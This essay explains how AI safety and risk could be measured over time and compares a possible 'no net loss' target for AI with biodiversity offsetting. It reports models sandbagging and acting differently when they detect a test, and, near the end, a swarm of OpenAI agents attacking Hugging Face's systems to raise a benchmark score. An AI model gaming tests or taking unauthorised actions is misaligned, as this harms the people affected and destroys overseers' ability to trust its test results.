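# Measuring AI Safety and Risk Over Time: Targets, Harm Counts and Aggregate Indices

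## What an aggregate indicator of AI risk measures

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, answer medical questions and drive cars. Their risks include bad advice and fraud, and many researchers take seriously the possibility that a future system will escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. One way to find out whether these risks are growing or shrinking is to measure the same figures in the same way every year and compare them.

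An *indicator* is a figure that stands for something nobody can observe directly, much as a high temperature stands for an infection. An *aggregate index* combines several indicators into one number, using weights that its makers choose. An aggregate index of AI risk would show how dangerous AI is this year, on a scale that allows comparison with last year. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who build such indices, warns that those who define a thing badly will probably measure it badly too. "AI safety" is hard to define because people use the phrase for at least five different quantities.

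### Five quantities under one name

*Capability* is what a system can do, whether or not it does it in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines it as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, under specific conditions. The conditions matter because the same model may do better at mathematics once its developers connect it to a calculator program.

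A capable system may still decline to do harm, so *how models behave in tests* is a separate quantity from capability. It covers tendencies, such as whether the system follows its user's intentions or refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Testers want to know how models behave in ordinary use but observe only the test, and Bengio and colleagues found that models have become more likely to tell the two apart. A model that recognises a test can pass it and behave differently elsewhere. It can also perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and this makes the capability figure wrong as well.

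An aggregate indicator can measure *what companies do to manage risk*. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models grow stronger. Outside assessors grade these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 50% for its system of monitoring risk and 0% for designating people who can challenge management's decisions. The assessors wanted the company to monitor more than its models' capabilities. Because the grade rates only the document, a company can score well without following its framework.

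*Harm that has occurred* includes deaths, frauds and sexual images made without the subject's consent. It happens outside the company, so developers' own tests cannot measure it. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) distinguishes between evaluations inside the provider, which inform the likelihood of harm, and data on effects in the world, which are needed to assess its severity. The assessment also depends on how far the analyst traces an incident's consequences, since an incident that causes little immediate damage can have grave effects later.

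*The risk of harm to come* combines the probability of possible harms with their severity. In the simplest version one multiplies the two for each harm and adds up the results:

$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of harm $i$ during the year and $s_i$ is its size. A one-in-1,000 annual chance of an event that would kill 100,000 people contributes 100 expected deaths a year, although in almost every year it kills no one. Some people would weight an irreversible catastrophe more heavily than this sum does, and measurement can't settle whether to do so because the choice depends on values.

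An imaginary assistant, Larch, makes the differences visible. All the figures below are invented.

| Quantity | Indicator | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of day-long programming tasks Larch completes | 30% | 55% |
| Behaviour in tests | Share of dangerous test requests Larch fulfils | 6% | 2% |
| Company practice | Outside assessors' grade for risk management | 70 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
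| Harm that has occurred | Confirmed injuries and losses in which Larch played a part | 400 | 600 |
| Risk of harm to come | Experts' estimate of the yearly chance that Larch helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The rows of the table are consistent with one another. The company trained a stronger model and taught it to refuse more dangerous requests. It also disbanded the team that could delay a launch, which lowered its score by 15 points. Harm rose because far more people used Larch. The risk of an attack fell because other firms, which make DNA to order, began to screen their customers. Without that screening, the experts might have put the chance at 1 in 300, with every other row of the table unchanged. Whether Larch was safer in the second year depends on the row, and an index that averaged the five rows would mostly reflect its makers' choice of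 weights.

### Counts, rates and baselines

The 600 cases are *gross harm*, which is all harm in which AI played a part, with nothing subtracted for harm that AI prevented. *Net harm* is gross harm minus the harm that would have happened without AI. Suppose the same people, relying on web searches and guesswork instead, would have suffered 380 such cases in the first year and 650 in the second. Larch's net harm then fell from 20 to −50 while its gross harm rose by half. Both figures are legitimate, but gross harm is a count of actual events, while net harm also requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

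*Exposure* is how much people use the system, in conversations, miles or tasks. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it as the opportunity for harm to occur, and they point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three things. One can write the mixture as a product:

$$\text{recorded cases} = \text{share reported} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per unit of exposure}$$

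If Larch held 100 million conversations in the first year and 300 million in the second, recorded cases fell from 4 per million conversations to 2. The true rate also halved if the share of cases reported stayed the same, and it fell further if journalists' growing interest in AI raised that share. The count alone doesn't show how much of a change comes from usage, reporting or the true rate, which limits every database of AI incidents.

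Net harm, rates and claims of improvement all involve comparison with a *baseline*, which may be actual, such as the level of harm in 2024, or hypothetical, such as a world without AI. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Developers often ask about *marginal risk*, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If ten successive releases each add 5% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks minor because the baseline rises with every release, yet the risk after the tenth is 63% above the starting point.

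### Leading and lagging indicators

A *lagging indicator* changes after the event it tracks, while a *leading indicator* changes before it. Counts of harm are lagging indicators. Their advantage is that they record actual events, but they are nearly useless as a warning of rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the count stays at zero in 999 years out of 1,000 on average, and rises only after the disaster has happened.

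Researchers therefore look for figures that change earlier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest the length of tasks that AI can complete alone, scores on tests with private questions, and how much AI speeds up AI research. They consider the last the most relevant to sudden gains in capability. They also rate growth in computing power as a robust signal, but note that computing power is necessary, not sufficient, for capability.

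That reservation applies to leading indicators generally, since each rests on an assumed link to what it is meant to predict. Testing that link is slow. The direct way to learn whether a model helps people do harm is an uplift study, in which researchers compare people who have the model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (March 2026) notes that a large study takes months, while new models appear weekly. It proposes reusing experiments on older models to find which quicker tests predict uplift, then applying those tests to new models. A test that predicts biological risk may not predict a jump in hacking skill, so each danger needs its own predictor. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, researchers can check a predictor only against experiments.

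### What a time series needs

Even accurate readings can't show a trend unless they all use the same definition. In a survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The two questions sound alike, but the answers are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years. A forecaster who asked one question this year and the other next year would find a large change even if the researchers' views had stayed the same.

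Exposure figures have the same weakness. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly established, reported over a billion weekly users of conversational AI. Use probably grew, but we can't infer 300 million new users in five months from these figures, because their definitions differ and one is a lower bound.

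The method must also stay fixed. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that, by August 2025, the best systems could complete software tasks that take people over two hours. The 2026 edition of their report gave about half an hour for tasks that systems complete "reliably". The second figure is lower because it uses a stricter standard of reliability, whereas the two-hour figure counted success in half of all attempts. Keeping the method fixed is difficult because systems often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years. Whoever maintains the series must then run the old test and its replacement side by side for a while, so that the two scales can be joined.

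The third element is stated uncertainty. A rise from 400 cases to 600 means little if the true figures could lie anywhere between 100 and 5,000. Mengesha and colleagues publish no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and they treat the lack of one as a finding.

The last requirement is a way to revise past values. Harm often comes to light late, as when a family sues in 2026 over a death in 2024. Reports have had the least time to come in for the latest year, so it will tend to look better than it was. Whoever maintains the series has to add the late cases and publish the corrected figures, preferably with the old ones still visible.

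### When a yearly report is too slow

The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difficulty of choosing how often to measure AI risk. Governments began the report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the first edition appeared in January 2025, with new editions planned every year. By October, the team had decided that a year was too long to wait between reports. In the first interim "Key Update", *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) explained that significant changes could occur within months and sometimes weeks. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of that year.

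The first update to the International AI Safety Report came out on 15 October 2025 and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. A second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025) team's announcement. The next full edition appeared on 3 February 2026 and used evidence from before December 2025, so even its newest evidence was about two months old. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 is part of a similar schedule, with thematic briefs between annual reports. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions, and monitoring should be closer to the continuous tracking used in quantitative finance.

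A monthly series gives earlier warning than a yearly one, but also more false alarms. Larch has 600 cases a year, or about 50 a month. If cases occur independently, chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 24, or 4%, and a monthly total by about 7, or 14%. Capability scores suit frequent measurement better than harm counts do, because a tester can rerun a test at will.

More frequent reports also do not yet form a time series, because their scope changes. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all covered in 2025, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability. That was a sensible choice for its readers, but anyone who derived a yearly "level of risk" from the two editions would be comparing different lists of dangers.

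### Three uses of an indicator

The least demanding use of an aggregate indicator is to *inform the public*. Readers need the direction of change, its rough size and an honest account of the uncertainty. They can weigh an imperfect figure against everything else they know, and the publishers can correct errors in the next edition.

An indicator that *triggers a decision* has to meet a higher standard, because someone must act when it crosses a threshold. The threshold has to be set beforehand, the reading has to arrive in time, and errors in either direction do harm. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), better measurement reduces the need for large safety margins. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50 and the test can be wrong by 10 points. A cautious company has to act at 40. If scores can also rise by 5 points before the next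 test, it has to act at 35. One framework that outside assessors graded includes an "alert threshold" to allow for such increases between tests.

The indicator must also suit the decision it informs. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on demonstrated capability, before a model reaches the public, and labour-market policy on observed effects such as lost jobs. They propose concrete triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, but are wary of "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. Thresholds are also hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their meaning once a system has crossed them. These problems are a good reason to use triggers that oblige somebody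 to reassess, but a weaker reason to reject automatic precautions where delay could be fatal.

An indicator must meet the most requirements when it is used as a *target*. It needs everything a trigger needs, plus a baseline, a level to reach, and someone with the power to reach it. It also has to stay informative when people are rewarded for moving it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Larch's makers could cut the share of dangerous test requests it fulfils from 6% to 2% by making the model more careful or by training it on the test questions, and the published figure would be the same either way. The first year's 6% was fairly trustworthy as public information because nobody yet had a reason to improve it. Once a regulator demands 2%, the figure depends on how the company reached it as well as on how the model behaves. A target of "no net loss", which conservation agencies apply to habitats,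 also requires an indicator good enough to show that a gain in one place makes up for a loss in another.

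## What "no net loss" means in conservation policy

A target of *no net loss* requires gains to fully balance losses, measured against a stated baseline. Developers may still drain a marsh or clear a forest if someone creates or saves an equivalent amount of nature elsewhere. This compensating gain is called an *offset*. Conservation agencies have pursued no net loss for more than thirty years and have had time to learn where it goes wrong.

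### From American wetlands to biodiversity law

Wetlands such as marshes, swamps and bogs hold back floods, clean rivers and shelter wildlife. By the 1980s the contiguous United States had only about 53% of the wetland area it had in the 1780s, according to *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001), a National Research Council expert committee's assessment of the country's offset programme. In 1987, at the request of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a conservation group assembled a forum of environmentalists, officials, academics and people from the oil, timber and farming industries. During his 1988 presidential campaign, George H. W. Bush endorsed the forum's main goal of no further net loss of wetlands before the forum had released its detailed plan, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Wetlands* (1988).

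In 1990 Congress told the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits to fill wetlands, to pursue "no overall net loss". The same year the Army and the EPA signed a *Memorandum of Agreement regarding Mitigation under CWA Section 404(b)(1) Guidelines*, which explained what the goal meant for permits. The goal covered the "values and functions" of wetlands, such as flood control, as well as their area. Functions are hard to measure, so from the start officials who lacked better information could use a looser indicator, acreage, and ask for at least one new acre per acre lost. The agencies also accepted that some permits would miss the goal because full compensation wasn't practicable.

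A government can also move closer to such a target by changing what it counts. In 1988 Bush promised to preserve all existing wetlands, however small. *Bush Offers New Wetlands Policy; Critics Assail It*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that three years later his administration announced rules that would protect only "high value" wetlands from development by landowners. A spokesman for the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, objected that the rules would allow development in places that flood for only part of the year, where many ducks nest.

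The idea spread beyond wetlands. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's lender to private companies, expects the projects it finances to achieve a net gain in critical habitats and at least no net loss in others. The OECD's *Scaling Up Biodiversity‑Positive Incentives* reports that at least 42 countries require offsets in some circumstances. About 13,000 offset projects cover roughly 150,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Bangladesh.

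England has one of the most ambitious rules. Since early 2024, most new developments there have had to leave biodiversity 10% above its level before construction. Developers calculate "biodiversity units" from the size, type, condition and location of each habitat, with adjustments for how hard a new habitat is to create and how long it takes to mature. If a field is worth 50 units, the developer must show how the finished project will provide 55, and must maintain the improved habitat for at least 30 years. Most developers aim to find all the units on their own site. *Nature finance* (Bull, 2026) estimates that off-site offsets make up about 7% of the units required.

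The English unit measures habitat, which is only a proxy for the species that live there. Studies cited by the OECD suggest that a 10% gain in units would bring small gains for plant species and negligible gains for birds and butterflies.

### Why offsets come last

Under most no-net-loss policies, an offset is the final step in a sequence called the *mitigation hierarchy*: avoid, minimise, restore, offset. For example, a company that wants to build a road across a marsh should first look for another route. If there is none, it should reduce the damage, perhaps by making the road narrower. It should then repair any land it damaged temporarily, such as the strip where the builders kept their machinery. It may offset only the harm that remains.

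The order matters because leaving a marsh unfilled is safer than relying on a replacement that may fail. The National Research Council concluded that nobody knew how to restore fens and bogs effectively, and strongly recommended leaving them alone. The 1990 memorandum also barred developers from using a promised offset to make a damaging site look better than a less damaging alternative. According to the OECD, though, only about a quarter of countries with offset policies require offsets to come last.

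Critics call offsets a "licence to trash" because developers can offer them in return for permission to cause damage. *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future*, a 2025 review by Maron, von Hase and colleagues, found mixed evidence for this. In parts of Australia and North America, offsetting quickly became more common than avoiding the damage. But when researchers gave developers software that calculated the offsets each layout would require, the final plans were much less harmful than the first drafts. Two other studies, in New South Wales and Florida, found no link between the introduction of offsets and the rate of ecological harm. An offset can discourage damage by putting a price on it, but only if regulators make developers pay, because otherwise offsetting is cheaper than redesigning the project.

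### The conditions for a valid offset

In *Biodiversity Offsets and the Challenge of Achieving No Net Loss*, Gardner and von Hase require gains to be comparable to the losses, additional to what would have happened anyway, and lasting. Comparability usually means replacing like with like, so a developer who destroys a wooded swamp restores another. Some policies also accept a different habitat of higher conservation priority.

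Additionality is harder to establish. Maron, Brownlie and colleagues (2018), in *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy*, imagine a threatened plant that is declining because of mining and grazing. The law makes mining companies offset their damage but does not cover grazing. A company wants to dig a mine that would destroy 500 plants. It offers to protect another part of its land, which has 700 plants, and estimates an 80% chance that this land would otherwise be mined. It therefore claims to save 0.8 × 700 = 560 plants, more than the mine would destroy.

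The claim is false, because anyone who mined the second area would have had to offset that damage as well, so the true gain is zero. The company could instead buy a neighbouring property with 600 plants, where grazing is going to kill 200. Removing the livestock would save those 200 and is expected to add another 50. This gain of 250 plants is genuine, but it is half of what the company needs.

The gain must also last as long as the loss, which is usually permanent for a mine or a housing estate. England's 30-year minimum is much shorter than that.

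Offsets can also come years after the damage. A developer can fill a marsh in days, but a restored one may need up to 20 years to work properly, according to the National Research Council. In 2017, funds around the world held at least $7.1 billion in unspent offset payments from developers for damage that had already happened. One remedy is a *mitigation bank*, whose owner restores land and sells the gains to developers as credits. This avoids the delay if the restoration comes first. But Theis and Poesch (2024), in *Mitigation bank applications for freshwater systems*, examined 47 American banks and found that they released most of their credits within the first three years. Some of these were advance credits, which a bank can release before it has produced any tangible ecological benefit.

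Regulators deal with uncertainty through *multipliers*, which require more than one unit of offset per unit destroyed. If half of all restoration succeeds, a developer has to restore two hectares for each hectare lost. When the offset protects existing habitat, the multiplier depends on how much danger that habitat was in:

$$m = \frac{1}{r}$$

Here $r$ is the share of the protected site that would have disappeared without protection. If the site would have lost 30%, the developer has to protect 3.3 hectares for each hectare destroyed. If it would have lost 2%, the developer has to protect 50. Regulators seldom ask for that much and tend to choose multipliers that industry seems able to deliver.

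### No net loss compared with what?

Suppose a project destroys 60 units of habitat that would otherwise have survived. As an offset, the developer protects a second site of 200 units, which would otherwise have lost 60 units (30%) to farming.

| | Today | Later, with neither project nor offset | Later, with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project site | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Offset site | 200 | 140 | 200 |
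| Total | 260 | 200 | 200 |

Whether this counts as a net loss depends on the baseline. There is no net loss relative to the expected decline, because the total is 200 units either way, but there is a loss of 60 units, or 23%, relative to today's 260.

A *relative* target compares the outcome with what would have happened without the project and the offset, while an *absolute* target compares it with a fixed level, such as today's. To meet an absolute target in this example, the developer would have to create 60 new units, because protecting existing habitat can't raise the total above 260. Most offset policies set relative targets, but England, South Africa and Australia's Northern Territory require absolute outcomes.

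Maron and colleagues argue that "no net loss" is meaningless unless someone specifies the baseline. When they examined prominent policies in 2018, they found little evidence that governments and organisations did so in detail. They suspect that most non-specialists take the phrase to mean no decline from the present, so a minister who announces no net loss under a relative rule may be promising something quite different from what voters understand.

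Relative baselines are also easy to manipulate. The expected decline is a forecast of what would happen without the offset, so nobody can observe later whether it was right. A developer who persuades the regulator that the site would have lost 40% of its habitat, instead of 30%, has to protect only 150 units instead of 200. If the true figure was 10%, protecting even 200 units averts a loss of only 20, which leaves 40 of the 60 destroyed units uncompensated.

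There is still a good argument for the relative version, because the developer in the example didn't cause the farming and it seems unfair to charge one company for another's damage. Maron and colleagues accept relative baselines in rules for individual projects for this reason. But if a government also promises that the national total won't fall, its project rules allow a decline that would break that promise. Either taxpayers have to pay for the missing 60 units or the government misses its goal.

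They reject outright the use of a future with the same development and no policy as a baseline. With that baseline, a government could announce a net gain if developers cleared 99 hectares of forest instead of the 100 they would have cleared without the policy.

### Whether the policies reach their goal

The American wetlands programme has the longest record. From 1993 to 2000 the Corps of Engineers let developers fill about 24,000 acres a year and required 42,000 acres of compensation, or 1.8 acres for each acre lost. Even so, the National Research Council was not convinced that the programme had achieved no net loss of wetland functions. The Corps' records were too poor to show what had happened to the replacement wetlands, and research suggested that developers often never built them or failed to meet their permit conditions.

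The rules also influenced what developers built. Some worried that a new site would fail the official test of wetness, so they dug permanently flooded ponds where a seasonal marsh would have served the area better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the ponds passed the test without providing what it was meant to ensure. A later study, which Maron and colleagues cite in the 2025 review, found that most of the wetland area gained by mitigation banks would probably not have existed without offsetting. But the new area still fell short of the losses by an average of 1,600 acres a year, and the researchers could not assess its ecological quality.

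National figures show how far the country is from the overall goal, but they are a poor test of offsets because wetlands also disappear for reasons that permits don't cover. Between 1986 and 1997, the country lost about 58,500 acres a year, 23% of the previous decade's rate, and losses to farming fell steeply. But the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) reported that net loss had increased by 50% since 2009, and that 670,000 acres of vegetated wetlands, such as marshes and swamps, disappeared between 2009 and 2019. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *New Wetlands Report Shows Accelerating Losses* (2024), the gains were in open ponds, which absorb less floodwater and support less varied wildlife. Net area doesn't reflect this difference, because an acre of new pond fully offsets an acre of lost marsh.

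Results elsewhere are uneven. The OECD cites a review of 24 offset projects, of which nine reportedly achieved no net loss on every outcome measured, eight on some and seven on none. Projects with a multiplier above one succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 17% for the rest, which fits the theory, although the sample is small. In the Australian state of Victoria, researchers compared offsets from 2006 to 2018 with an estimate of what would have happened without them. They found that 47% had brought no additional benefit, 22% had led to a worse result than having no offset, and 30% had brought a gain. Auditors in the German state of Hesse found that 17% of the offset measures they checked had never been carried out.

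A large mine in Madagascar, one of the better cases, was on track for no net loss of forest because its offsets slowed deforestation elsewhere. This worked only because people were clearing the surrounding region quickly, which left a lot of loss to prevent. The forest still shrank, since the result is relative to the deforestation expected otherwise. Researchers also couldn't tell whether the offsets had made up for the harm to the mine site's many rare species.

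Even perfectly enforced offsets might not achieve no net loss. In *Local conditions and policy design*, Sonter, Simmonds and colleagues (2020) simulated 18 offset policies at four sites in Australia, Brazil, Indonesia and Mozambique. They mapped future mines, plantations and other projects, placed offsets according to each policy's rules, and used the area of native vegetation as a proxy for biodiversity. They used a separate model to estimate how much clearing would have happened anyway. Some policies protected four hectares of existing vegetation for each hectare destroyed, while others restored two hectares of cleared land. The policies also differed in where the offsets had to be and whether they had to replace the same type of vegetation.

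None of the 18 policies achieved no net loss at any site, even though the simulation assumed that every developer complied and that protecting one place never pushed the clearing somewhere else. At the Australian site, protecting four hectares prevented less than half a hectare of loss. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the multipliers somewhat arbitrarily, so the failure partly reflects that choice. More importantly, they found that larger multipliers would often be impossible. Once the land for offsets runs out, the only way to prevent further net loss is to stop destroying habitat. At the site in Mozambique, some policies needed a multiplier above 60. In Indonesia, developers were going to clear 6,311 square kilometres of forest, and offsetting that required restoring 12,622 square kilometres, about twice the land available.

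The simulated policies also did little for the wider regions. At three of the four sites, they reduced total vegetation loss by less than 10%, because most of the clearing came from industries the rules didn't cover.

### The case for keeping offsets

Offsets may look worse than other conservation measures partly because their goal is explicit, which makes it easy to see when they miss it. Maron and colleagues point out in the 2025 review that few governments set a number for what a national park must achieve. Researchers estimated that Costa Rica's protected areas prevented deforestation on about 10% of their land over 37 years. If the government had promised 50%, the same result would count as a failure. A recent meta-analysis of many kinds of conservation measures found improvement in about two-thirds of cases.

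The same reviewers acknowledge that this defence has a limit. A park that achieves less than people hoped is a missed opportunity, but when an offset falls short, the regulator has lost a habitat it might have saved had it known the offset would fail.

Bull defends offsets against recent opposition. The European Commission's criteria for environmentally sustainable business activities now exclude them, as does a leading standard for companies' nature targets. He expects that without offsets or something equivalent, governments would again leave both damage and compensation unmeasured, and the compensation would then almost certainly fall short. Funding for nature would also fall, since offsets provided about $11.7 billion in 2022 and may be its largest private source.

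Bull thinks that practice has probably improved considerably. Maron and colleagues found relatively little improvement, even though most of the remedies have been known for more than a decade. They attribute this largely to resistance from industries that want cheap and easy permits. Victoria, for example, weakened its aim from net gain to no net loss. England learned from Australia's mistakes when it chose a fixed baseline, so progress is possible, but the overall record better supports Maron and colleagues' more pessimistic view.

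Bull's point about measurement is stronger, but it supports counting losses more than trading them. A regulator could make developers publish the damage they do without accepting offsets as compensation. Somebody would still have to repair the damage, and Maron and colleagues see no promising substitute for offsets in doing that. Under a tax on damage, for instance, a developer could destroy an irreplaceable habitat while the government spent the money on one that is easy to replace.

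## Whether no net loss can be a target for AI

Conservation agencies use no-net-loss targets to stop the total amount of habitat from falling. A no-net-loss target for AI would instead stop the total danger from rising, so anyone who made AI more dangerous in one way would have to make it less dangerous in another. Whether that makes sense depends on which quantity the target would limit.

### Capability, expected harm or the gap

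A no-net-loss target for AI could hold the capability of the best model constant, but this would freeze that capability because no offsets would be possible. Wetland losses can be offset because a country's wetland area is a sum, so a new marsh can make up for one lost elsewhere. If one company trains a model stronger than the current best, its competitors can't compensate by weakening theirs, because the target depends only on the best model.

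Another candidate is total expected harm. Capability could then rise as long as safeguards made the harms sufficiently less likely. Larch, the invented assistant, became more capable in its second year, so it would break a freeze on capability. It might still meet a target for expected harm, because the estimated chance that it would help with a mass-casualty attack fell.

The last candidate is the gap between what AI systems can do and people's means of controlling them. Company leaders came closest to this version in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing improvements in capability so that risk prevention has time to keep up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a company would cross each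 limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, focused more on society's defences than on the developers' own. He said that developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

In 2023 Altman had described a slightly different goal, a rising ratio of safety progress to capability progress. A ratio can improve without the gap narrowing. Suppose 10,000 people work on capability and 1,000 on safety, and a training programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capability to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, but the gap stays at 9,000 people and the capability workforce grows by 5%.

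### The argument for the target

The case for letting developers balance increases in danger against decreases rests on five premises:

1. People can measure the increases and decreases in a common unit.
2. They agree on a baseline.
3. A decrease of one kind can make up for an increase of another.
4. The decreases would not have happened anyway.
5. If the exchange goes wrong, someone can reverse it.

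If all five are true, developers who balance every increase leave the world no more dangerous than it was at the baseline. The other two versions need much more than a freeze on capability, which involves no exchange and so needs only a measure of capability and a baseline.

### A common unit

Researchers can measure capability fairly well, although any single score depends on which tests go into it. Expected harm has natural units, such as deaths or dollars, but the probabilities are hard to estimate. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 50, their disagreement may be larger than the effect of any safeguard a developer wants to count.

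The gap between capability and control has no natural unit. Researchers could measure capability by the tasks a model completes and control by the share of misbehaviour that their monitoring catches, but they can't subtract one from the other. They could convert both into expected harm, but that would make this target the same as the previous version. Or they could pair each level of capability with a milestone in control, as Pachocki suggests. This avoids the need for a common unit, but a company that misses a milestone can't make up for it with progress elsewhere.

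Some people who work on AI safety do think in terms of an exchange rate. In an online debate after the release of ChatGPT, one participant proposed judging research by its safety progress minus its acceleration of AI, multiplied by a rate $X$:

$$V = s - Xc$$

Here $s$ is units of safety progress and $c$ is units of capability progress, where each unit takes a similar amount of labour to discover. $X$, which nobody has measured, is how many times as much harm a unit of capability does as a unit of safety does good. The participant preferred ten units of safety with one unit of capability to one unit of safety alone. That preference is right if $10 - X > 1$, which means $X$ is below 9. Someone who thinks $X$ is 20 should prefer the one unit of safety alone.

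### An agreed baseline

A target that holds danger at today's level is attractive only if today's level is acceptable. Keeping expected harm constant may also require models to behave better as they become more capable. In mid-2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that act on their own over many steps, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had asked them to attack the company. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could cause a catastrophe.

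Companies tend to prefer a relative baseline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he and his co-founders thought Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist, partly because they expected competitors to copy its safety practices. He acknowledges that this works best if Anthropic is the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Nobody can observe the baseline, a world without Anthropic, just as nobody can observe how much forest would have disappeared without an offset. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

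This baseline also makes each company's responsibility look small. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one company would slow AI down by less than 10%, and perhaps speed it up, since its staff and computing power would go to competitors. Suppose there are five leading companies and losing any one would slow progress by 8%. If each company offsets its own 8%, together they offset only 40% of the total. Governments have the same problem when rules for individual building projects let the national total decline.

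Anthropic's reported early stance on the frontier, the level of the most capable existing models, was another target with a relative baseline. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic, reportedly believed after a conversation with Amodei that the company was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier. Someone else who talked to Amodei in October 2022 similarly believed that Anthropic would build frontier models for research, release only its second-best ones, and wait for others to move first. The first two versions of Claude fitted that description.

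These are reports of private conversations, not a formal promise. One critic thought that Anthropic had strongly implied such a policy but accepted that it may never have explicitly committed to one. An employee who had tried to understand the company's strategy before joining never got the impression that it would stay behind the frontier. Anthropic later told someone who asked that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art.

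Even a formal promise of this kind would have been weak. The baseline would have been the best model anyone else had released, so whenever a competitor released a stronger one, Anthropic could have matched it as quickly as it liked. People would also have disagreed about whether Anthropic was keeping the promise. The company believed that Claude 3, released in 2024, was noticeably beyond the state of the art, while some observers thought it was barely better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on most tests. Anthropic's September 2023 safety policy had a better baseline because it excluded other companies' language models, so Anthropic could not justify a dangerous release by pointing to a competitor's.

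### Capabilities offsetting

In 2026, users of the online forum LessWrong debated whether individuals could balance capability against safety. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had proposed that safety researchers at AI companies pledge to refuse capability work, take on a safety project only if they judged it net positive, and stay in touch with critics outside the companies. Axios quotes Gao comparing a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

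Another participant suggested a pledge that would allow capability work. Under this pledge, called *capabilities offsetting*, employees would estimate how much harm they do by advancing capability and donate enough to safety causes to cancel it. The case for it is economic. Governments already tax noise and pollution instead of banning them, and people buy carbon offsets for their flights. If employees are going to do the work anyway, it is better that they pay for the damage, and their donations could greatly increase safety funding. In the mitigation hierarchy's terms, people who take Gao's pledge would avoid the harm, while those who take this one would go straight to offsetting it.

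The participants could not agree on how much to donate. Suppose an employee's capability work counts as one salary's worth. If one unit of safety makes up for $x$ units of capability, and each donated dollar buys a fraction $e$ of the safety work it would ideally buy, the break-even donation as a share of salary is:

$$d = \frac{1}{x e}$$

In a separate discussion of training programmes, one person guessed that a new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capability researchers, but said 10 wasn't crazy. Someone in the offsetting debate put $x$ at about 20, but still thought the break-even donation was around 100% of salary because money is a poor way to buy safety work. Those figures imply that $e$ is about one twentieth.

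| One unit of safety makes up for | Donation if money buys safety at full value | Donation if it buys a twentieth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of capability | 10% of salary | 200% of salary |
| 20 units of capability | 5% of salary | 100% of salary |
| 100 units of capability | 1% of salary | 20% of salary |

The guessed exchange rates alone change the answer by a factor of ten. Adding the uncertainty about what money can buy widens the range to 1% to 200% of salary. Salary may also be a poor measure of the harm. If an employee's work does three times the damage estimated from salary, every figure in the table triples.

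The participant who suggested the pledge guessed that the field spends about 1,000 times as much on capability as on safety, and that a universal 10% pledge might bring the ratio down to 10:1. That would be true only if all the spending went on salaries. If salaries were a fifth of it, and computing power most of the rest, the pledge would bring the ratio down to about 48:1.

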